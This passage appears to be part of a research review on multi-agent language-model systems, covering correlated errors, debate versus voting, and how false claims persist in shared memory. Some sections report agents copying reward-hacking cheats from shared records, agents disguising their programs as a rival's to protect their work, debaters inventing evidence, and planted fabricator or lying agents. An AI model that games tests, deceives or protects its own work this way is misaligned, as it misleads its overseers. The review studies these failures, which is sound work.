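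Three existing systems store information about agents' abilities or past work, but none of the papers describing them tests whether measured accuracy helps a group settle a disagreement. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a memory with profiles of what each agent can do, which the system uses to divide up work and form teams. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), a manager agent keeps an "expertise directory", but it lists what each agent contributed in the last round, not how often the agent was right. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, gave agents a shared store of records showing how others had completed tasks. Agents that searched the store performed better and needed fewer steps, but it holds procedures and does not rate the agents.

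The scores should come from questions with known answers, because agents that rate one another blur the differences between them. In the model in *Towards Group Learning* (2022), a judge that is right with probability pⱼ estimates the accuracy of an expert whose true accuracy is pₑ as

pⱼpₑ + (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₑ)

which is how often the two would agree. A judge that is right 60% of the time would therefore rate the 90% agent at 58% and the 60% agents at 52%. The best agent would still rank first, but it would no longer look much better than the rest.

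Even an accurate registry might have little effect if agents only read it. The teams on the Moon task knew who had the best ranking but still bargained with that agent. The software could instead collect each agent's private first answer and apply the weights itself, so the agents would have no chance to compromise.

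## When agreement among agents counts as evidence

Collecting each agent's first answer privately stops agents from copying one another or bargaining, but they may still make the same mistake separately because they learned it from the same training data or read it in the same document. The more often that happens, the weaker a unanimous answer is as evidence.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number of agents, *n*, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

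Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* agents are right. If *p* is above 1/2, this approaches 1 as the group grows. When each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

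*Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives the standard conditions for Condorcet's jury theorem: there are two options, and voters are equally accurate, are right more than half the time, and err independently. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the theorem doesn't need equal accuracy. Independence matters more, and means that one agent's mistake on a question doesn't make another agent's mistake on it more or less likely.

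Independent agents often disagree, even when each is usually right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 of them are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet two or more agents will dissent on 61% of questions. If a large group rarely disagrees, either its questions are easy or its members are making the same mistakes.

### The effective number of opinions

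The error correlation, *r*, is 0 when agents' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. To see what it does to a vote, consider how much the share of correct answers varies from question to question. For *n* independent agents the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Correlation adds a term for every pair of agents, and the variance becomes

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The effective number of opinions is the number of independent agents whose average would vary by the same amount. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it from this variance as

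n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between agents, r, is 0.5, five agents count as about 1.7 independent agents and a hundred count as about 2. However many agents a developer adds, the equivalent number of independent agents never exceeds 1/r.

This formula describes how much a vote varies, not how often the majority is right. Two hypothetical groups show the difference. In the first, each agent is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. In the second, all the agents copy one member's answer on 43% of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

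| | Independent agents | Trick questions | Occasional copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one agent | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Effective number among 101 agents | 101 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Majority of 101 is right | Almost 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Five agents who all agree are right | 99.7% | 88% | 82% |

Agents in the last two groups have the same individual accuracy and the same correlation, but the accuracy of the groups' majority votes differs by ten points. The group with the more accurate majority vote is less reliable when its agents all agree.

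Pairwise correlations also can't determine how often every agent fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models answered 330 mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17 (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answers to those problems. This rate was about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

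### How alike language models err

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that err independently would agree more often than random choice predicts, but a tempting option can still mislead a whole group.

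Newer studies measure the error correlation directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared three models' calls on stocks.

| Source | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
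|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.96 | 1.03 |

Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. Labels from ten people on the same items were worth about 5.8 independent opinions, but the human majority also defined the right answer, which may inflate that figure.

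Forecasting errors can be highly correlated even if the forecasters share no misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But even perfect forecasters would err together when an unlikely event happens, because nobody could have foreseen it.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Chen found correlations of 0.53 within developers and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 within and 0.38 across on a harder set. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as Google's models were with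 one another (0.40).

Agreement among copies of one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among different models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. They estimated how strongly the underlying tendency to err was correlated between votes. The median correlation was 1.00 when they asked the same model again with some randomness, compared with about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. The errors themselves are less correlated than this underlying tendency, so these figures can't be used in the formula above. Taking the majority of three answers from one model brought almost no benefit.

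Anthropic's August 2026 report describes similar behavior in open-ended work. Besides the 18 agents that chose the same branch name, several agents in a writing workshop, given no subject, each titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group was asked to make something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents on similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different contexts.

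### Stronger models make fewer but more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for developer and architecture. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that pairs of their three strongest models, each right 91–93% of the time, failed together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Adjusting for how hard each item was for the small models hardly changed this.

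Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may explain part of the pattern. When the key is wrong on an item, every strong model is marked wrong for answering correctly, and such items make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors when it makes few real ones. Random mistakes in the key barely changed the correlation among the small models, but the effect could be larger for strong ones.

A higher correlation doesn't make strong models worse checkers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, it is

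p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers that each accept 30% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, will both accept about 13% of them. Two that each accept 8%, with a correlation of 0.56, will both accept about 5%. The second pair is safer despite its higher correlation because each checker makes fewer mistakes. For the same reason, pairing models from different families helped little when Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly.

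Some shared errors can be caught without an answer key if the checkers judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both checkers accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error. Across datasets, 22% to 70% of the shared errors in the models' answers were of this second kind.

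### Debate or vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that debate by itself does not make agents more likely to be right, so it may not correct mistakes that agents share when they answer separately.

One model treats an agent's belief as a tally. For example, five agents each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, which gives each a 3/5 chance of answering correctly. Each agent then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds them to its tally. On average three of the five are right, so the average tally becomes 6 to 4, which is still a 3/5 chance. The chance rises to 8/10 in a group where all five answers are right and falls to 4/10 where only one is, but across many groups the gains and losses cancel. This makes the chance of a correct answer a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

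In this example, a vote on the agents' first answers is right 68% of the time. After one round of debate, this falls to about 67%, because the agents have become more likely to be wrong at the same time.

The proof assumes that an agent's belief in the right answer matches the average belief of those it hears from, that every answer counts equally, and that nothing in the messages helps an agent tell right from wrong. Real agents read one another's arguments, so the last assumption is the most doubtful. Choi and colleagues tested the prediction with groups of five agents on seven benchmarks:

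| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Qwen's result depends on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six, the averages were almost equal (73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate). Llama did worse with debate both on arithmetic and on the other six. Both are small models from 2024.

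Debate can beat a vote when an agent has the right answer and the others can recognize it. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the ways debate changes accuracy. Accuracy rises when the group adopts a right answer that would have lost the vote, or finds one that no agent had at first, and falls when the group abandons a correct majority answer. Suppose a vote is right on 75% of questions, and a minority has the right answer on another 10%. If debate leads the group to adopt the minority's answer in 40% of those minority cases, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, but if the group also abandons 5% of its correct majority answers, it loses 3.75 points.

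In one set of tests, the older Qwen2.5 3B gained little from debate. Qwen3 4B averaged 74.8% accuracy with debate and 71.6% with a vote over 20 answers. Most of that gap, though, came from 60 moral questions, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%.

Other work identifies conditions that can make debate favor the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate raises expected correctness if agents' stated confidence tracks whether they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows the same for agents that can accurately critique one another's answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that research has found the most consistent gains when agents run on different models, and the clearest gains when some agents have information that others lack. A hidden profile is an extreme case, because voting cannot pool facts that agents have never mentioned.

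Choi and colleagues also tried to protect right answers. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, Qwen's average after two rounds rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below a plain vote. When the researchers used the answer key to lock in every correct answer, the average reached about 83% after five rounds, because agents had often found the right answer and then abandoned it.

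### Slower communication

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a group can also settle on a false belief by sharing evidence too quickly. In Zollman's model, scientists choose between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know it. In each round, each scientist uses whichever method looks better and shares the results with certain colleagues. If everyone gives up on the new method, nobody collects the evidence that could show it is better.

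When every scientist sees every result, a few unlucky early trials can put the whole community off a new method at once. If the scientists are connected in a ring, so that each sees only two neighbors' results, those trials become known more slowly, and someone far away may still be testing the method. In Zollman's simulations, scientists connected in a ring took longer to settle on a method but chose the better one more often.

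In a 2010 paper, Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists could protect diversity, as sparse communication did, but that combining the two could keep a community from settling on a theory for a very long time.

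Critics doubt how widely the result applies. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that sparse networks were better only when learning was hard, with few scientists, little data per round and a tiny difference between the methods. Otherwise, full communication was about as reliable, and it was faster. Frey and Šešelja changed several of the model's simplifying assumptions and concluded that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context.

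For AI agents, the argument applies best when they choose what to investigate, as in hunting for software bugs. It has little bearing on agents that debate a fixed question, since no new evidence comes in. In Choi and colleagues' tests, agents that saw only some of the others' answers did about as well on average as agents that saw them all, differing by roughly a point either way.

Sharing answers can also help. In *Experimental evidence for structured information-sharing networks reducing medical errors* (2023), Damon Centola and colleagues gave clinical cases to 2,941 clinicians. Some reconsidered their answers alone, while others did so after seeing the answers of anonymous peers in an online network. The networked clinicians made fewer diagnostic errors and recommended better treatments. The least accurate clinicians improved, and the best did not get worse. The trial compared networks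 with working alone, so it does not show whether sparse networks work better than dense ones.

An earlier experiment by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Centola (2017) suggests why sharing can work. When people estimated quantities, the more accurate ones revised their estimates less, which pulled the average toward the truth as long as nobody held a central position in the network. This difference in how much people revised breaks the symmetry in the martingale argument. For agents to benefit in the same way, they would have to revise their answers less mainly when they are right, and an agent's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

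### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

A group whose members all agree can assign someone to argue the other side, but in experiments on people, this works less well than having a member who really disagrees. In Charlan Nemeth and colleagues' *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate.

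*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. Including a member who preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. In a later experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups a hidden profile, a task in which members have to combine what each of them knows to identify the best option. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong option almost never found the right one. Those that initially disagreed found it more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong.

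A dissenter who is wrong can still help by making the group look at more of the evidence. An appointed critic may have less effect because colleagues can discount objections they know the role requires.

Instructing AI agents to disagree or to agree can make their conclusions less reliable. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's answers. When the debaters had to defend opposite sides, they invented evidence and overstated their case to win over the judge. In this setup, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone. Debaters who had to reach agreement repeated each other, and stronger models gave up correct judgments to match weaker partners.

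A third version did better than both and, on average, better than the stronger model alone. Its debaters were asked to add missing evidence and concede good points, and software checked that their quotations were exact. This fits the mixed results on HiddenBench of telling agents to dissent. A developer can get closer to sincere dissent by giving one agent a different source or model, so that it has its own grounds for disagreeing.

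### When to overrule a majority

Even a sincere minority usually loses the vote. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict when it should win. Agents running on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions, first alone and then over two rounds of debate. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them (25.5%).

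He and colleagues blame correlated errors, but the figure alone doesn't establish that. If three independent agents each answered yes-or-no questions correctly 74.5% of the time, the minority would also be right in 25.5% of their splits.

Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier that uses 22 features of a debate, such as how often agents changed sides, whether the minority brought new arguments, and how much support each side received. It overturns the majority only when the minority looks very likely to be right.

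| Who decides the split | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

GPT-4o sided with more correct minorities than the classifier did, but it overturned even more correct majorities. Minority Sentinel was most reliable on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were right, probably because a lone agent can point to a specific mistake in a calculation.

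The gain is small, and He and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each benchmark using the same questions they report results on. Using one cutoff for all benchmarks reduced the gain to 1.1 points. The classifier must also be trained on past debates with known answers, and eight of its features come from GPT-4o, though removing those lowered performance by only 0.3 points.

A simpler adjustment is to change how many agents must agree. If approving faulty code does far more harm than rejecting good code, a group can require four votes out of five. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold by how much harm each kind of mistake does reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for correlated errors brought the reduction to about 16%.

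### What diversity costs

A developer often has to include weaker models to get more varied errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model alone was right on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made the majority more accurate.

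Adding weaker models to make a group more diverse can raise or lower its accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number of opinions rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset the mixed group scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% scored by GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a safety dataset, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed group scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%. A weaker model improves the group's accuracy only if it is right often enough when the stronger ones are wrong, which a developer can measure on a few hundred questions with known answers.

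Diversity also takes time and money. Each added agent costs about as much to run as the first but usually brings less new information. Kohli estimates that five judges provide 90% of the independence of nine. Someone then has to resolve any disagreements. Zollman's sparse networks are more reliable partly because they delay the decision.

Differences among agents do the most harm when the agents act on them, as they did when three agents in an Anthropic experiment converted one program into three languages. Some of the agents disguised their own programs as a rival's to protect their work.

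## Why a false claim outlives its correction

When the researcher in the supplier team corrects its figure from 12% to 21%, the work based on the old figure doesn't change. The false claim may also remain in a shared summary that says "within contract limits" and in old messages still in the agents' contexts. An agent that reads any of these can adopt the claim again without opening the researcher's notes.

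Each copy of a false claim can also look like independent evidence for it. Suppose an agent starts with no opinion on whether the supplier is within its limit and treats every message as right 80% of the time. If four colleagues tell it that the supplier is within the limit, each message multiplies the odds by 4, bringing them to 256 to 1. One equally reliable correction lowers them only to 64 to 1, so the agent remains over 98% sure of the false claim. If it knew that all four messages came from a single reading of the log, the odds would be only 4 to 1, and the correction would bring them back to 1 to 1.

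Outdated conclusions drawn from a fact can cause errors even after the fact itself is corrected. In experiments with agents that keep a long-term memory, *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that correcting a fact but leaving an outdated conclusion drawn from it cut the accuracy of later answers from 99.6% to 90.7%. The agents kept retrieving the old conclusion and reasoning from it.

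### The continued influence effect

People also keep using claims that they know have been withdrawn. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, after Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants in that study read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first group referred to the paint and gas more often when explaining the fire. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers and confirmed the result.

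People may keep relying on a false claim after its correction partly because they don't revise the conclusions they had already drawn from it. They must also draw new conclusions from it, because Johnson and Seifert found that participants corrected immediately, before they could have drawn many conclusions, relied on the claim just as much as those corrected later. Groups of agents could have both problems, because their old conclusions stay in files while they write new ones.

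The false claim kept its influence when it explained what had caused the fire, but not when the story mentioned it only in passing. Giving people another cause reduced the effect more than just denying the first one. A denial alone leaves the story incomplete, and according to *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, readers may prefer an account that contains a discredited claim to an incomplete one. The same paper notes that an alternative explanation usually weakens the effect without eliminating it. The benefit can also fade. When Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues (2025) combined an alternative explanation with a warning about misinformation in *Do the protective effects last?*, people's reliance on the false claim rose again over seven days, although they still remembered the correction.

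On average, a false claim has only a small influence after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, just large enough to be statistically significant. But they found that corrections worked less well when people had seen the false claim several times, when it came from a credible source, or when time had passed before the correction. Agents that quote one another's reports can easily create the first two conditions.

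Findings on people suggest that the supplier team's correction would work better as "84 of 400 parts were defective, which is 21%; the earlier note swapped the digits" than as "the 12% figure is wrong", because the longer message gives the analyst a number to calculate with. Agents also have an advantage over people, since a developer can delete a sentence from a file or restart an agent with an empty context.

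### False memories of a discussion

Many people wrongly remember that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Shared false memories like this are called the Mandela effect, and Xu, An and colleagues tried to produce them in language models in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026). They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a discussion in which the other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer. In some tests, the model answered with the discussion still in its context. In others, it condensed the discussion into a short summary of beliefs, then answered in a new conversation with only that summary.

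| Model | Correct answers lost right after the discussion | Correct answers lost when working from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

Summarizing a discussion often weakens a false claim. Twelve of the 13 models lost fewer correct answers when they worked from the summary. GPT-5 recovered almost completely, but most models carried much of the error into the new conversation. The summary preserved the false belief, but the agent could no longer inspect the arguments for it.

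In a second version, the five other agents had roles, including one that invented supporting details, one that posed as an expert and one that pretended to be won over. These roles made the group more persuasive to nine of the 13 models when they answered immediately. The results for answers based on a summary of these discussions are unreliable, because for most models they conflict with the error rates in the same paper. For example, the paper reports that GPT-5 lost 1.7% of its correct answers while its error rate rose from 17.6% to 39.3%, but a loss that small could raise the error rate only to about 19%.

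Xu and colleagues also tested defenses. Prompting GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and justify any departure from it cut its immediate losses from 46.0% to 17.8%. Prompting it to examine the discussion for signs of manipulation cut them to 26.5%. The first defense depends on the model knowing the answer, but the supplier's analyst does not know the defect rate.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of resistance cut the share of correct answers it lost in the discussions with roles from 99.5% to 18.2%. But the model also abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the other agents agreed with them. Adding examples in which it accepted good advice solved most of this problem. The model then abandoned 1.1% of its correct answers when the others agreed with them and 21.5% when they argued for a false answer.

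### What happens when the source leaves

In that study, a single model faced a group that already agreed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, followed false claims through groups whose members could also publish what they believed. Each group had five honest agents and one "fabricator", which was instructed to promote a false claim. The 540 claims were all about invented things, such as a seventh member of a real pop group. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a small simulated web, read its neighbors' messages, gave its opinion and updated a private memory. Honest agents that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which others could then find.

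When the researchers simply asked the ten models about the claims, the models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the share of honest agents that accepted a claim averaged 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. A lack of background knowledge may explain some of this acceptance, since it is not unreasonable to believe several articles about a new pop singer if nothing contradicts them. It cannot explain all of it, because the four Qwen models also accepted 82.4% of claims that were impossible by definition or by the laws of physics.

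To test persistence, Yu and colleagues silenced the fabricator from the fifth round but left its articles online and the honest agents' memories intact. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. Acceptance ended at most 2.6 points higher in groups whose fabricator stayed active, so nearly all the damage had occurred by the fifth round. The test used only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

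The published articles seem to have had the most influence on whether agents accepted false claims. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 85.0% of false claims when they could only search the web, 27.5% when they could only talk, and 84.4% when they had the web, conversation and memory together. Agents with only a private memory accepted 6.6%, but nobody had told them anything false to remember, so this does not show that memory is harmless.

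Honest agents did not have to repeat the false claim for it to be accepted. When they published nothing, the fabricator's own articles still led to 83.1% acceptance. In a separate test with ten search results, extra copies raised acceptance slightly, from 88.1% with one fabricated article to at least 98% with five or more.

The false beliefs also affected later work. When the researchers asked honest agents for three recommendations in a category, such as fitness bands, 13% to 76% of the answers included the invented item, depending on the model and whether it could search again.

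Yu and colleagues tried two precautions from the start and two corrections after the fabricator had gone silent, all with Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | Honest agents accepting the claim at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Reminder to think independently | 79.7% |
| Labels marking the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent | 27.8% |

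The official labels could do little to counter the false claims, because the original pages never mentioned the invented things and so didn't contradict the claims. A refuting article helps only if it appears among an agent's three search results, whereas a direct message reaches every agent. More than a quarter of the agents still accepted the claim after a direct correction. The false articles stayed online throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much removing them would have helped.

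### One false witness

An agent can do similar damage with a single statement if it is the only source for a fact, or one of very few. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave groups of five agents 120 stories about an object that people move from place to place. Each agent saw some of the moves, and together they had seen enough to work out where the object ended up. They shared what they had seen, then discussed it for three rounds. Exactly two agents had seen the final move. In half the runs, one of those two lied, for example by inventing a later move that put the object back.

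With one liar in the group, a majority of the other four agents found the right location in 14.2% of runs, compared with 72.5% when everyone was honest. About half of the failures with a liar ended in agreement on the false location, and the rest ended in no agreement. The groups ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok 4.5, and all three models did much worse with a liar. Grok did best of the three in honest groups and worst in groups with a liar.

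The other witness to the final move reported it truthfully, and the group discussed that report about as often as the false one. But agents endorsed the liar's version in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25.4%. An invented later move is hard to refute because it fits everything the honest witness saw.

Yan and colleagues also traced each statement back through the messages that had passed it on. By the last round, agents that relied only on the true report were on average 1.3 steps from the original witness, while those relying only on the false one were 2.7 steps away. The agents relying on the false report were increasingly citing colleagues who had cited the liar, which looks like growing agreement to an agent that doesn't trace the chain.

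In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness made one statement and then left before the discussion. When the statement contained no information, the remaining agents found the right location in 93 of 120 runs (77.5%), so they usually did not need the witness. When the statement was the lie, their success rate fell by 46.7 percentage points, to about 31%. This was close to the result when the liar stayed and kept arguing, so the honest agents sustained the false belief even after the liar had left.

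Adding outside observers reduced agreement on the false location but did not lead more groups to the true one. Three observers who had seen none of the moves read the finished discussion and judged for themselves where the object was. A majority of them chose the true location in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants, and the false location in 18 runs, compared with 51. When the observers joined the discussion, agreement on the false location fell by 90% across the whole group, but agreement on the true location also fell. The observers went back to the original statements and rarely endorsed either location. Adding observers is useful where a wrong decision is worse than no decision, but somebody still has to find new evidence, such as by looking where the object is.

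### A rejected example that agents still copy

An organization can try to correct its shared memory by labeling an entry as wrong. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this kind of label on cheating. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

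AI agents cheated far more once they could see a teammate's cheat in a shared record. In one experiment, 96% copied a cheat that was labeled "accepted" in the record. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always labeled "rejected", 59 (34%) cheated too.

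Warnings from honest agents worked better. When agents could see one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. The same warning helped much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Clearing the context also seemed to help. In a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

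Models differed sharply in how they responded to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also found that cheating spread through shared memory, most strongly to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7 and less to Claude Opus 5.

These experiments measured behavior, and an agent can copy a cheat while knowing that it breaks the rules, because the code passes the test however it is labeled. A rejected claim offers no such reward, so agents may find it easier to ignore. The results only suggest that a label might fail to stop a false belief, but they are a good reason to test labels before relying on them.

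### Rules for shared memory

It is probably safest to remove a false entry from everything the agents can read. A developer who needs it for an audit can keep it in an archive the agents do not search. Vaid recommends testing whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading, but neither Vaid nor Yu and colleagues tested removal. Deleting only the original entry would not be enough, because outdated conclusions drawn from it can still seriously mislead agents after the source is corrected.

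Finding those conclusions requires each entry to link to its sources and to the work that uses it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording where a memory came from, whether it is still valid, and which claims, actions and later memories relied on it. *PACMI* (2026) uses such links to pass a correction along. In the supplier report, it would mark the 12% as "superseded" and the 6,000 defective parts as "needs verification", and keep the recommendation on record as "historical only". Existing formats often don't support passing corrections along. According to *MemShift* (2026), three formats for portable memory record where an entry came from, but only one can store the version of the source document, and it has no rule for withdrawing entries when the document changes.

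A conclusion linked to a false claim can still be correct. If the company renews contracts with any supplier that is certified or under the defect limit, a certified supplier still qualifies with a defect rate of 21%. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* distinguishes between a conclusion being linked to a false claim and being wrong. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models often gave up a correct answer when part of its support was withdrawn, even though other evidence still justified it. A correction should therefore trigger a check of dependent work rather than delete all of it.

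Memory also needs to count a claim's original sources instead of its repetitions, and models do this badly on their own. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on several copies of one news report. Llama 3.2 accepted the claim 71% of the time when three copies came from three outlets and never when all three came from one outlet, although the evidence was the same. Adding a note that all the copies had one source barely changed its answers. The same note made another model reject every claim, including true ones. Gemini Pro accepted reworded copies more often than identical ones, which is worrying because agents constantly reword one another's findings.

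Software can count the original sources behind a claim before an agent sees the evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several methods, including deleting duplicates and giving each original source one vote. The software needs reliable links from each piece of evidence to its sources. These links must also cover less obvious common origins, such as a shared document collection or search tool, which *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about.

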